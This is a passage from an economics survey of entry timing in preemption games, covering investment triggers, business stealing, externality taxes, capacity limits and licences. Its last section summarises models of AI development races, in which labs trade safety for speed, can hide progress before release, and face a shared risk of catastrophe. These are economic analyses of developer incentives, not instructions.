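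A fourth firm puts the same pressure on the third, which then enters sooner. That gives the second less reason to hurry, so the first can expect more time alone and enters earlier again, at 1.47. Each additional firm shifts the first entry in the opposite direction from the previous shift, and by a smaller amount, because the effect starts further from the first firm in the order of entry.

Bouis and colleagues proved that the first of three firms enters later than the first of two but earlier than a lone firm, provided that the firms enter one at a time. For more than three firms, they relied on the numerical example. When β is 2, as in the example with round numbers, the indifference condition can be solved exactly. It gives

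(r − μ)I/Y₁ = D₁ − D₂ + D₃ − … ± Dₙ/2,

where the last term has a plus sign if n is odd and a minus sign if n is even. Suppose that profit per firm falls to 40% of the lone firm's profit with two firms and to 20% with three. The first entrant's trigger is then 2 times the break-even level for one firm, 1.25 times for two and 1.43 times for three. The alternation continues, with smaller and smaller changes, as long as each new entrant takes less profit from the others than the previous one did.

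The paper's subtitle calls this pattern "the accordion effect", because the gaps between successive entries widen and narrow in turn. It can also occur without adding a firm. If a market with three firms becomes less profitable, the third firm enters later, the second earlier and the first later.

Bouis and colleagues conclude that a policymaker who wants a market to start early should hope for an even number of potential entrants. But the investment trigger differs greatly only between two firms and three. It is 2.5% lower with four firms than with three, and only about half a percent lower with six than with five.

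A related model without uncertainty produces the same chain of reactions. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) studied firms that wait because the cost of investing falls steadily over time. They proved that, for any number of firms, only one sequence of entry dates is possible and all firms receive the same payoff. In *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (2013), they found that the first entry into a Cournot market never happens earlier with more than two competitors than with two.

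### When the first two enter together

Sometimes the threat from the third firm is so strong that the first firm gets no time alone in the market. Suppose that two firms earn almost as much each as one would alone, but three earn very little. Each firm then gains little from being first rather than second, and mainly wants to avoid being third. The race for second place brings the second entry forward to a market size at which even a lone firm would prefer to wait. No firm wants to enter even earlier to be alone for a while, so two firms enter at the same time.

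With β equal to 2, the first two firms enter together when D₂ is at least halfway between D₃ and D₁, meaning that the second firm reduces profit per firm by no more than the third does. This is a special case of a formula that Bouis and colleagues derive for any β. Under the formula, joint entry becomes more likely as volatility rises, because firms are then less eager to invest early. In one of their examples, D₁ is 10, D₂ is 6 and D₃ is 2, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5% a year. The firms enter one at a time if volatility is below about 22%, and the first two enter together if it is higher. In the main numerical case, the second firm reduces profit so much that joint entry does not occur at any level of volatility.

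Joint entry is an exception to the odd-even pattern. In one example, β is 2, and each firm earns 90% of a lone firm's profit when two firms are in the market and 20% when three are. If only two firms can enter, the first waits until the market is 1.82 times the break-even size. If three can enter, two of them enter together at 1.25 times that size, so adding the third firm makes the first investment happen sooner.

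Larger groups can form in the same way. In an example by Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, profit per firm is 340 with one firm in the market and falls to 320, 300, 280 and 270 as four more enter. The five firms enter one at a time. If profit with three firms is 308 instead of 300, the second and third firms enter together. If it is 316, the first three enter together. Preemption alone is enough to explain these simultaneous entries, which an observer might otherwise attribute to firms learning from one another or agreeing to act together.

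Firms can also enter together by mistake if a market is already larger than the first trigger when it opens, for example because a government has just lifted a ban. In the numerical case with two firms and a starting size of 2.21, each firm would like to enter, but only if the other doesn't. In Bouis and colleagues' equilibrium, the firms choose at random whether to enter. Their formulas imply a 31% chance that both enter at once, in which case each investment is worth 42% less than it costs. This risk cancels out the advantage of being first, so each firm's expected payoff is only 0.58, the same as the second entrant's.

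### How this differs from small steps

In both kinds of model, most of the rent disappears with only two or three firms. Every unit in Grenadier's model earns the same rent whenever a firm builds it, but when each firm makes one large investment, the rent depends on the order of entry. In the numerical case with three firms, the first earns 0.4% of its sunk cost, the second about 5% and the third 76%. The last firm earns the same rent as a lone firm would, however many others have entered before it. At the time of the first entry, all three positions are worth the same, because the third firm has to wait for the market to grow more than ninefold. With ten firms, the last has to wait for the market to grow about a hundredfold, so each firm's opportunity is worth almost nothing at the start.

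Competition also shortens the wait when each firm makes one large investment, whereas firms in a competitive industry that grows in small steps wait for the full uncertainty multiple. With ten large entrants and an uncertainty multiple of 1.76, the first waits only until the market is 1.18 times the break-even size. It can invest sooner because its profits keep growing with demand until the second firm enters, by which time the market is more than three times as large. Fear of preemption removes about three-quarters of the margin above break-even that a lone firm would wait for.

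This fraction depends on the case. Bouis and colleagues repeated the three-firm calculation with higher demand elasticities, and their results imply the following figures.

| Demand elasticity | Lone firm's trigger, multiple of break-even | First of three firms, multiple of break-even | Rent of the first of three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.7% |
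| 2 | 3.22 | 2.21 | 11% |

A higher elasticity lowers the rent in Grenadier's model but raises it in this one, because firms here adjust their output to demand, and a higher elasticity makes their profits grow faster and fluctuate more. At an elasticity of 2, the volatility of profit is 20%, and the first of three firms still waits until the market is more than twice the break-even size.

The last firm's comfortable position depends on a fixed number of potential entrants. *To preempt or not to preempt?* (Rossetto, 2025) assumes that another firm is always ready to enter. The right to enter later is then worth nothing, as in Leahy's industry, and a firm enters as soon as its investment is worth what it costs. Higher volatility still delays entry when risk is low or moderate, for the same reason as in Caballero and Pindyck's model. Rossetto cites a 2020 study of the Italian gas industry by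 Pavan and colleagues, who found that firms entered earlier after a change in regulation increased the number of potential competitors. This fits the overall effect of preemption, but it doesn't test whether the presence of a third firm delays the first firm's entry.

The assumption that firms are identical also matters for the order and timing of entry. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2012), in *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games*, give an example with three unequal firms in which the most efficient one doesn't enter first. *Sunk costs, entry and clustering* (2023) finds that if firms' sunk costs differ enough, they always enter in order of cost, starting with the lowest-cost firm.

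The other assumption is that the market is new, so firms earn nothing before they invest. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that two firms may both wait a long time and then invest together if they already earn profits that a rival's investment would reduce. Steg compares this choice between racing and joint delay to the choice among his own equilibria for firms that expand in small steps.

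Competitive firms that invest in small steps choose the same dates as a planner would, but this isn't guaranteed when each firm makes one large investment. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013) found that in Cournot markets, every entry after the first comes earlier than is best for society.

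## When does competition invest too early, and when do firms keep a reward for waiting?

Small competitive firms invest when a social planner would choose to, because the price each one receives equals the value its output adds to society. This equality does not hold for a large entrant, because part of its revenue comes from its rivals' lost profits.

### Entrants that take business from rivals

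In the market from Pindyck's antitrust paper, where the price equals 10 minus total output, a lone firm earns 25 a year. If a second firm enters, each earns 11.1. Buyers gain 9.7 a year from the lower price, but the first firm loses 13.9, so the entry adds only 6.9 to the total surplus of buyers and firms. The entrant's own gain is 60% larger than society's because it ignores its rival's loss, an effect economists call business stealing. The first firm to enter, by contrast, earns less than it adds to total surplus. It earns 25 but adds 37.5, and the other 12.5 goes to buyers.

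Now suppose the number of buyers fluctuates at random, with β equal to 2, and each firm invests once. The table compares the best times to enter with the firms' own choices, calculated from the indifference condition of Bouis and colleagues. Each figure is the market size at entry, as a multiple of the size at which a lone firm would break even. The planner in the first row controls when firms enter but lets them compete freely afterwards.

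| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1.33 | 7.2 | 20.6 |
| One potential entrant | 2.00 | – | – |
| Two potential entrants | 1.29 | 4.5 | – |
| Three potential entrants | 1.47 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

A lone firm waits too long to enter. Fear of a single rival makes the first firm enter earlier, at almost exactly the right point, but the second firm enters when the market is less than two-thirds of the right size for its entry. With three potential entrants, the second firm enters when the market is less than half the right size.

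### Harm to people outside the industry

Even small firms invest too early if part of the cost falls on others. If each unit of investment causes one-off damage of e to outsiders, the planner's trigger rises to p*(1 + e/I), while competitive firms still invest at p*.

Di Corato and Maoz (2023), in *Externality control and endogenous market structure under uncertainty*, derive the same rule for pollution and other damage that continues as long as firms produce. In their model, each firm commits to producing one unit a year forever at a yearly cost of M, and the last unit adds D′ a year to the damage. The planner's trigger is the competitive trigger times (M + D′)/M. Because D′ rises with total output, the gap widens as the industry grows.

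Investing too early can still leave society better off than not investing at all. Di Corato and Maoz (2018), in *Production Externalities and Investment Caps*, describe producers who bear 80% of the full cost of their output. If uncertainty makes them wait for a price 50% above their own cost, that price is 20% above the full cost. In the example with round numbers, a unit built at 0.08I is worth 2I to society, so it has a net benefit as long as the harm is less than I.

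If the harm is 0.5I and the price starts at 0.04I, a unit built at the competitive trigger of 0.08I adds 0.125I in present value. Waiting to build it until the price reaches 0.12I would add 0.167I, so competition loses a quarter of the possible gain.

### Can market power make up for the harm?

Cournot firms with fixed plans wait for a price of p* × nγ/(nγ − 1), so they also invest later than competitive firms. Setting this equal to the planner's trigger gives

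e/I = 1/(nγ − 1).

The right side is the rent at exercise, so the firms' timing is right for society when the harm from a unit equals the profit on it. Each firm delays investment to protect the price of its existing units, and in this case the loss it would take on those units equals the harm it ignores. Volatility doesn't affect the condition, because it raises both triggers by the same percentage.

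With an elasticity of 1.5, a monopolist invests at the right time if the harm is 2I, two firms do if it is 0.5I, and five firms do if it is about 0.15I. If the harm exceeds 2I, even a monopolist invests too early.

The next table uses the round-number example to show society's net benefit from future investment, as a percentage of what a planner would achieve. A negative figure means that society would do better to ban new investment.

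| Harm per unit | Best trigger | One firm | Two firms | Five firms | Perfect competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080I | 56% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.15I | 0.092I | 62% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5I | 0.120I | 75% | 100% | 91% | 75% |
| I | 0.160I | 89% | 89% | 46% | 0% |
| 2I | 0.240I | 100% | 0% | −156% | −300% |

A small gap between the actual and the best number of firms matters little when the harm is small, but when the harm is large, too many firms can do far more damage than too few. A firm that waits too long still makes only worthwhile investments, but one that invests much too early makes investments that cost society more than they are worth.

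The match between harm and market power is a coincidence, and several things can disrupt it. Two firms that can react to each other may preempt each other and end up investing at 0.08I, in which case the duopoly delays no more than perfect competition does. The elasticity of demand also matters. For a harm of 0.5I, two firms get the timing right at an elasticity of 1.5, but it takes five at an elasticity of 0.6. If the harm per unit rises as the industry grows, the right number of firms falls over time. The formula also assumes that all the harm falls on outsiders, so it doesn't cover a disaster that would ruin the firms too.

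A tax can produce the same delay without a monopoly. If competitive firms pay a tax of e on each unit, their cost is I + e and they invest when the planner would. Di Corato and Maoz prove that a tax equal to the harm from the last unit is optimal, provided the regulator raises it as output grows. If the regulator must set one permanent rate at the start, a limit on total output can work better when the harm rises steeply.

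A tax equal to the full harm is too high if market power already makes firms delay investment. With a tax of 0.5I, two firms wait for a price of 0.18I instead of 0.12I. With five firms and a harm of 0.5I, the right tax is 0.3I.

### Limits on entry

Di Corato and Maoz find two faults with limiting the number of units, a policy a regulator might prefer. Until the industry reaches the limit, firms enter at the same price as they would without it, which is too early. Afterwards nobody can enter, even if demand grows so much that another unit would be worth its full cost.

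The best limit is the capacity at which a unit built at the competitive trigger adds nothing to welfare. In the round-number example, this is where the harm from one more unit reaches I. The best limit rises with volatility, because firms then wait for higher prices and each unit is worth more to society when they build it. If the harm per unit is constant, the regulator should either set no limit or stop entry immediately.

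A limit on capacity is much more harmful if firms have to race for the remaining places. Di Corato and Maoz build on Bartolini (1993), who showed that such a race ends in a sudden rush. With a demand elasticity of 1 and an uncertainty multiple of 2, the rush starts when the industry is at half the permitted capacity. All the remaining firms then enter at once, and the price falls from 0.08I to 0.04I. The entrants just break even at this price because nobody can enter after them to hold down future prices. But they give up the whole benefit of waiting, because each knows that a firm that waits will be shut out.

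Licences prevent the rush if each one gives its owner a secure right to build one unit at any time. Firms then go back to entering one after another at 0.08I. Di Corato and Maoz calculate welfare of 554 without a limit in a numerical example where half the total cost falls on outsiders and volatility is 30%. A limit of 25 units lowers welfare to 459 with licences and to −1 without them. At a volatility of 10%, firms enter at much lower prices, so welfare without any policy is −112. An immediate ban raises it to 71.

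### Limits on the price

Firms also need to receive the full market price to match the planner's timing. A price ceiling makes them wait too long, as in Dixit's model. They invest too early if the government guarantees a minimum price by paying producers the difference whenever the market price falls below it. In the round-number example, a guarantee of 0.02I lowers the trigger from 0.08I to about 0.075I, and a guarantee of 0.03I lowers it to about 0.066I.

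The second guarantee wastes only about 4% of the social benefit of new investment. But at a guarantee of 0.04I, firms can't lose money, so they invest at the break-even price. Society gains nothing from the new investment, because taxpayers bear all the risk that made waiting worthwhile.

In principle, a price ceiling could correct for outside harm by delaying investment. For a harm of 0.5I, a ceiling of about 0.051I would make competitive firms wait until the right point, when demand would support a price of 0.12I. But the ceiling causes a shortage whenever demand would support a higher price, and small mistakes in setting it greatly change when firms invest. With a ceiling of 0.045I, they would wait until demand would support a price of about 0.20I.

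### Projects that rivals cannot take

The other main result for perfect competition, zero profit, relies on the different assumption that every firm can carry out the same project at the same cost. Novy-Marx studies an industry where this isn't true, even though it has infinitely many firms and none can affect the price alone.

Like the owner of the fifteen-storey building in his property example, each firm in his model must tear down what it has before building something larger, so firms with a lot to lose hold back. For example, he considers it almost inconceivable that Boeing, with its large business in 747s, would develop a new jumbo jet before Airbus, which made no jumbos when he wrote.

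Identical firms could not stay identical in such an industry, because if they all rebuilt at the same time, the price would drop, and any one of them would have done better to build earlier or later. Firms of different sizes take turns. The owner of the smallest building gives up the least by rebuilding, so it builds next and becomes the largest. It then doesn't compete to build again until all the others have rebuilt.

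Construction costs rise more than in proportion to a building's size, so larger buildings need higher prices to pay for them. New construction therefore slows the rise in the price without stopping it. If costs rise with the square of the size and the demand elasticity is 1.5, growth in demand that would otherwise have raised the price 1% above its previous peak raises it by only 0.6%.

This percentage determines how much of the reward for waiting survives. Write δ for the share of demand growth that still reaches the price at a new peak. In Leahy's industry δ is 0, and for a lone firm with a protected project it is 1. Novy-Marx's formula for the value of a unit's revenue implies that a firm with one small project that nobody else can take earns a rent of

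δ/(β − δ).

The firm's trigger doesn't depend on δ. In the round-number example it is 0.08I in every row of the table.

| Share of demand growth that reaches the price | Value of a unit when the firm invests | Rent at exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00I | 0% |
| 30% | 1.18I | 18% |
| 60% | 1.43I | 43% |
| 100% | 2.00I | 100% |

Firms in Novy-Marx's model can rebuild many times, but they wait for the same 43% premium. With the round-number values and quadratic costs, an owner waits until the additional revenue from a new building is worth 1.43 times the construction cost. The new building is then about 2.9 times as large as the old one. Just before the owner rebuilds, the right to rebuild now and again later is worth about three-quarters as much as the future revenue from the existing building.

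Novy-Marx writes in the abstract of his paper's published version that option premia are "even unmitigated" by competition. He means that the right to expand makes up as large a share of a firm's value in his industry as in a standard model that ignores competition but has the same long-run growth and variability of prices. Competition still lowers the value of both the firms' existing buildings and their right to expand.

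The same comparison shows that firms wait longer than the standard model predicts. New construction softens price rises, but nothing softens price falls. As a result, whenever firms build, they expect the price to drop soon, which makes them more cautious.

How well Novy-Marx's model describes real estate depends on how much neighbouring sites differ. Bulan and colleagues found that nearby competitors made Vancouver developers much less sensitive to local risk. This would be surprising if each site were as protected from competition as in the model, so condominium sites in the same neighbourhood are probably close substitutes.

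### Firms with unequal costs

Differences in cost don't by themselves make competitive timing inefficient, though they do let some firms earn more than others. Baldursson and Karatzas remark that their model of efficient investment could easily allow for firms with different running costs.

The model by Kardaras and colleagues assumes diminishing returns. Suppose that 10% more capacity raises a producer's profit by about 8%. When the producer stops expanding, the last unit of capacity earns just enough to justify the investment, and the average unit earns 25% more than that. Rivals can't compete away this extra profit, because only the producer itself can expand its own plant on those terms. A producer that starts with a lot of capacity may not invest for a long time, because the price first has to rise enough to justify adding more.

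Differences in discount rates do affect efficiency. In the round-number example, a firm that discounts at 8% instead of 4% waits for a price of about 0.13I. If 4% is the right rate for society, the firm invests too late, even though it has no market power and harms no one.

Novy-Marx (2009), in *Competition, Productivity, Organization and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, finds that when a few unequal firms share a market, how long they delay investment depends on the Herfindahl index (the sum of their squared market shares), not just on the number of firms. Low-cost firms grow until their larger shares make them as reluctant to expand as their less efficient rivals.

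In an example with an elasticity of 1.5, three firms have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If capital is the only cost, these shares are stable when the second and third firms need 33% and 56% more capital per unit of output than the first. The Herfindahl index is 0.46 and its inverse is about 2.2, so on average the three firms hold back as much as 2.2 equal firms would. Their average rent is 44%, compared with 29% for three equal firms. The calculation for outside harm should therefore use the inverse of the Herfindahl index for n, rather than the number of firms. The match is still only approximate, because a planner would prefer the most efficient firm to build all the new capacity.

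### Who earns the reward for waiting?

Licences help distinguish the reward for waiting from the scarcity of the opportunity. Competitive firms invest at 0.08I whether or not entry is limited, as long as nobody has to race. The right to enter is worth something only if entry is limited, because then no newcomer can hold down the price that the last entrant's unit earns.

In the round-number example with an elasticity of 1.5, a licence is worth about 0.40I when the price is 0.08I and the industry has reached half its permitted capacity. A firm that uses its licence at that point pays I for a unit worth 1.40I. Firms earn the additional 0.40I because the number of licences is limited, not through waiting alone, since they wait for the same price in both cases.

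The firm that waits also doesn't necessarily keep the surplus. Di Corato and Maoz cite Bartolini's result that a government can collect all of it by selling the licences in a competitive auction. The buyers would still wait for a price of 0.08I, but their expected profit after paying for the licence would be zero.

Land works in the same way. At a price of 0.04I, a protected site on which the owner can build one unit is worth 0.25I. Someone who buys the site for that amount and waits to build until the price reaches 0.08I earns only a normal return. The scarcity rent goes to whoever owned the site before its purchase price reflected the chance to build on it. Any owner still has to wait, because building at 0.04I would destroy the site's entire value.

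## What do models of AI races say about adding another developer?

In the models so far, a firm that invests too early loses money on its own project, and any harm it does to outsiders doesn't affect its profits. In models of AI races, developers that build more capable systems raise the chance of a disaster that would end every firm's profits, including those of the firm that caused it. These developers wait so that safety research can catch up with their systems, whereas a mining company waits for news about the copper price.

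Each firm fears being ruined by a disaster, so it has a reason for restraint that a polluter doesn't have. But a firm that holds back falls behind its rivals, and it can't prevent the disaster if they continue.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Each team decides only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down. Some newer models allow such responses, and in these, information about rivals can reduce the danger.

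### How far two firms go before they stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose technology advances at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning money from what it has built. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate is the probability per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. While either firm is still developing, the hazard rate depends only on the frontier, which is the technology of the leading firm. Once both firms have stopped, it drops to zero, because the danger comes from developing new systems, not from using existing ones.

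If a firm continues for another month after its rival has stopped, its profit will be permanently higher by some percentage, but it also risks losing everything. The firm should continue as long as the yearly percentage gain exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

This rule gives a lower and an upper bound for the frontier. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the upper bound is where it would stop if its rival had just stopped level with it. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the frontier ends up between these bounds in every equilibrium, provided that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's percentage gain from advancing. The firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times, both short of it.

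A firm that always believed its rival was about to stop would go exactly as far as the upper bound. It is like the myopic firm in Leahy's industry, which expects nobody to invest after it. That firm's mistake did no harm, but here two firms that make the same mistake go further than they would if they could agree on when to stop, because part of what each gains by advancing comes at the other's expense and both bear the risk.

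Suppose firms A and B are both still active at the upper bound. If A stops, B sees it immediately. A is then level with B and will not move again, so B's gain from going further no longer justifies the risk, and B stops too. A can therefore end the race by stopping. If A continued, it would at best do as well as if B stood still, and beyond the bound even that gain is too small to justify the risk.

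Fudenberg and Koh begin with a public example of these preferences. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the model, firms can stop at the upper bound without an agreement, as long as each can immediately see what the other does.

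### The same race with more firms

A contest for a prize of fixed size shows what another firm changes. Let tᵢ be the number of years for which firm i has advanced. Its share of the prize is

e^(g·tᵢ) / (e^(g·t₁) + … + e^(g·tₙ)).

With g equal to 0.3, a firm one year ahead of a single rival gets 57% of the prize. As a firm advances, its profit grows at a yearly rate of g times the fraction of the prize it doesn't yet have. When n firms are level, each has 1/n of the prize, so a firm that advances increases its profit at a yearly rate of g(1 − 1/n).

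Let the hazard rate be 0.02t, which is 2% a year after one year and 20% after ten. Setting the gain equal to the hazard rate gives an upper bound of

t = g(1 − 1/n)/0.02 = 15(1 − 1/n) years.

| Number of firms | Yearly gain from advancing | Upper bound, years | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 7.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 20% | 10 | 63% |
| 5 | 24% | 12 | 76% |
| 10 | 27% | 13.5 | 84% |
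| No limit | 30% | 15 | 89% |

For two firms, this is a special case of a contest that Fudenberg and Koh analyse. They give no example with more firms, but they note that their argument for the upper bound extends to any number. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it stop. This continues until only one firm is left, and that firm also prefers to stop.

The bound rises with the number of firms because a firm with a smaller share of the prize has more to win from others. If two firms are level, each can win at most the other's half, while each of ten level firms can win up to 90% of the prize from the others. In both cases, the most a firm can lose is all of its own profit.

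A single firm already has the whole prize, so it would take no risk. The second firm therefore raises the bound by as much as all later firms combined. The first rival also had the largest effect in Grenadier's industry, removing three quarters of the rent.

Since the prize doesn't grow, the firms as a group gain nothing from the race. If they could make a binding agreement, they would stop at year zero.

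The figures in the table are limits, not forecasts. With two firms, the lower bound is about 3.7 years. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which both firms know from the start which of them will stop first. With these numbers and a discount rate of 4%, the first firm stops after about 6.9 years and the second after about 7.2, so the frontier ends up close to the upper bound.

The effect of additional firms depends on how quickly the danger grows. In their examples, Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard rate that rises exponentially, often by about 40% a year. At that rate, the upper bound for an unlimited number of firms is only 1.7 years above the bound for two, because the danger soon exceeds any gain that more rivals could create.

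The effect of adding a developer also depends on how the firms compete. Fudenberg and Koh consider Cournot competitors whose technology lowers their production costs. In one of their numerical cases, the upper bound is 0.59 units of time for two firms. Repeating the calculation gives 0.96 for three firms and 1.22 for four. The bound rises without limit as firms are added, because the percentage gain from lower costs is proportional to the number of firms. But if a firm's progress raises its profit by the same percentage whatever its rivals have done, the lower and upper bounds coincide, and rivals have no effect on how far the frontier goes.

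### Slow news and distrust

Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. If news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until the disaster happens becomes an equilibrium.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm's profit grows 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks 25% a year from its rival's. As long as either firm keeps going, the disaster arrives after one year on average. The discount rate is 10%. If both firms stop now, each is worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.18 times that profit. If one firm stops and its rival never finds out and keeps racing, the firm that stopped is worth 0.74 times that profit. A firm that stops first therefore loses little compared with what it gains if the rival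 follows.

At a hazard rate of 1 a year, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to travel. A lower hazard rate makes racing more attractive, so news has to travel faster to rule out endless racing. At a rate of 0.55 a year, the threshold falls to six years.

When news travels faster than this, the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so the frontier can move past the upper bound. When the delay in news is short, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before the rival's stop becomes known.

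Distrust can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does, and that its rival can't tell. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

| Probability that the rival is rational | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race until the disaster in every equilibrium |
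| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until the disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

Faster news of a rival's decision can make things worse if trust is low. Two rational firms might both plan to stop today, each hoping the other will too. If news travels fast, a firm can instead continue briefly and stop once it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, but if both do this, neither stops. When the probability that a rival is rational is about 8%, an average news delay of less than 2.3 years rules out the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

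Fudenberg and Koh study delays and distrust only for two firms. Having more firms would probably make distrust more harmful, because one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being such a firm, the chance that everyone is willing to stop is 90% with one rival but 66% with four.

### Pausing while safety catches up

In *Racing to Ruin*, the technology does not become safer over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold that rises at a constant speed, representing progress in safety research and in the institutions that deal with AI. There are again two firms, but each can now change its speed at any time and can resume after a pause. Developing systems below the threshold is safe. If either firm is above it, both face a hazard that continues even during a pause, until the threshold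 catches up.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by 15%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 2.5% a year and neither takes any risk.

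In equilibria where the firms base their speeds only on the current state of the race, their behavior depends on the hazard rate. Below 2.5%, the faster growth outweighs the danger, and no equilibrium keeps the firms level with safety forever. Above 10%, a leader does better to slow down to the speed of safety for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. Slowing down reduces its growth by 10 percentage points but removes a larger risk, so racing at all times is not an equilibrium. Between 2.5% and 10%, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

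In this middle range, both firms prefer the slower path, but neither can bring it about alone. If its rival races anyway, a firm that slows down gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. The threat that any departure will start a permanent race can keep both firms on the slower path.

The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that there is a fixed delay before a company releases a new system, and that until then the system earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to rivals. During this delay, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead that its rival can never close. At a discount rate of 10% and a hazard rate of 3%, the firms in their example can keep pace with safety only if the delay is less than about 11 months. At a hazard rate of 5%, the delay can be as long as 4.7 years, and at 10% or more its length no longer matters.

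Faster progress in safety also helps, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If safety in the example advances at 80% of full speed, the two limits fall from 2.5% and 10% to 1% and 4%. The firms can then sustain the slower path at levels of danger that were previously too low to restrain them.

### What makes each lab race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of competitors in an AI race. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so labs that move more slowly know more about safety when they reach each level of capability.

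Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. The reduction is measured in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the race. A common rule that slowed all labs equally would be worthwhile for them as a group if each month of delay reduced cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. For N competing labs, the required reduction is

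Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the main case with three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The required reduction is about 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

| Reason to go faster | Size, % a month |
|---|---|
| Earlier profits | 0.25 |
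| Danger to the other labs that each lab ignores | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 |

The ignored danger depends on N because a lab that slows down reduces only its own share of the industry's hazard. With three labs, that share is a third, so the industry's hazard would have to fall three times as fast to make the delay worthwhile. An additional lab shrinks this share and gives each lab another rival from whom it can take the prize.

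Gan's results for different numbers of labs are as follows.

| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race, months | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The risk hardly rises after the fourth lab because the labs already use 95% of their computing power for capabilities. That is the maximum, since safety takes a fixed 5%.

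The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities. If κ were half as large, three labs would face a 49% chance of disaster, slightly less than two labs face in the main case. Uncertainty about how much a head start matters is therefore at least as important as the difference between two labs and three.

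The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If labs must first count all the danger their own research causes, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The contest and the labs' failure to count all of that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither figure is the contest's true share. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, the contest's average share over the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

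The table also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens after that. Each lab may then do less capability research when another enters. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because more labs can cause the disaster.

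Restraint by one lab lowers the risk of disaster, but far less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

Labs in Gan's model can't respond to each other's progress during the race, so watching rivals doesn't deter them. Sharing findings does help. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger of the frontier they all share. The labs would then choose the same speed as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and the model doesn't account for their findings reaching foreign rivals.

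### New resources or the same resources divided further

Each additional lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. But the number of developers can also rise because existing chips and researchers are spread over more companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

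If another developer enters and the industry's total resources stay the same, firms shift some of those resources from safety to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Firms in markets below this size can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, while firms in larger markets race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Limiting computing power is therefore a different policy from allowing a merger that leaves total resources unchanged, and they find that either can help in some circumstances.

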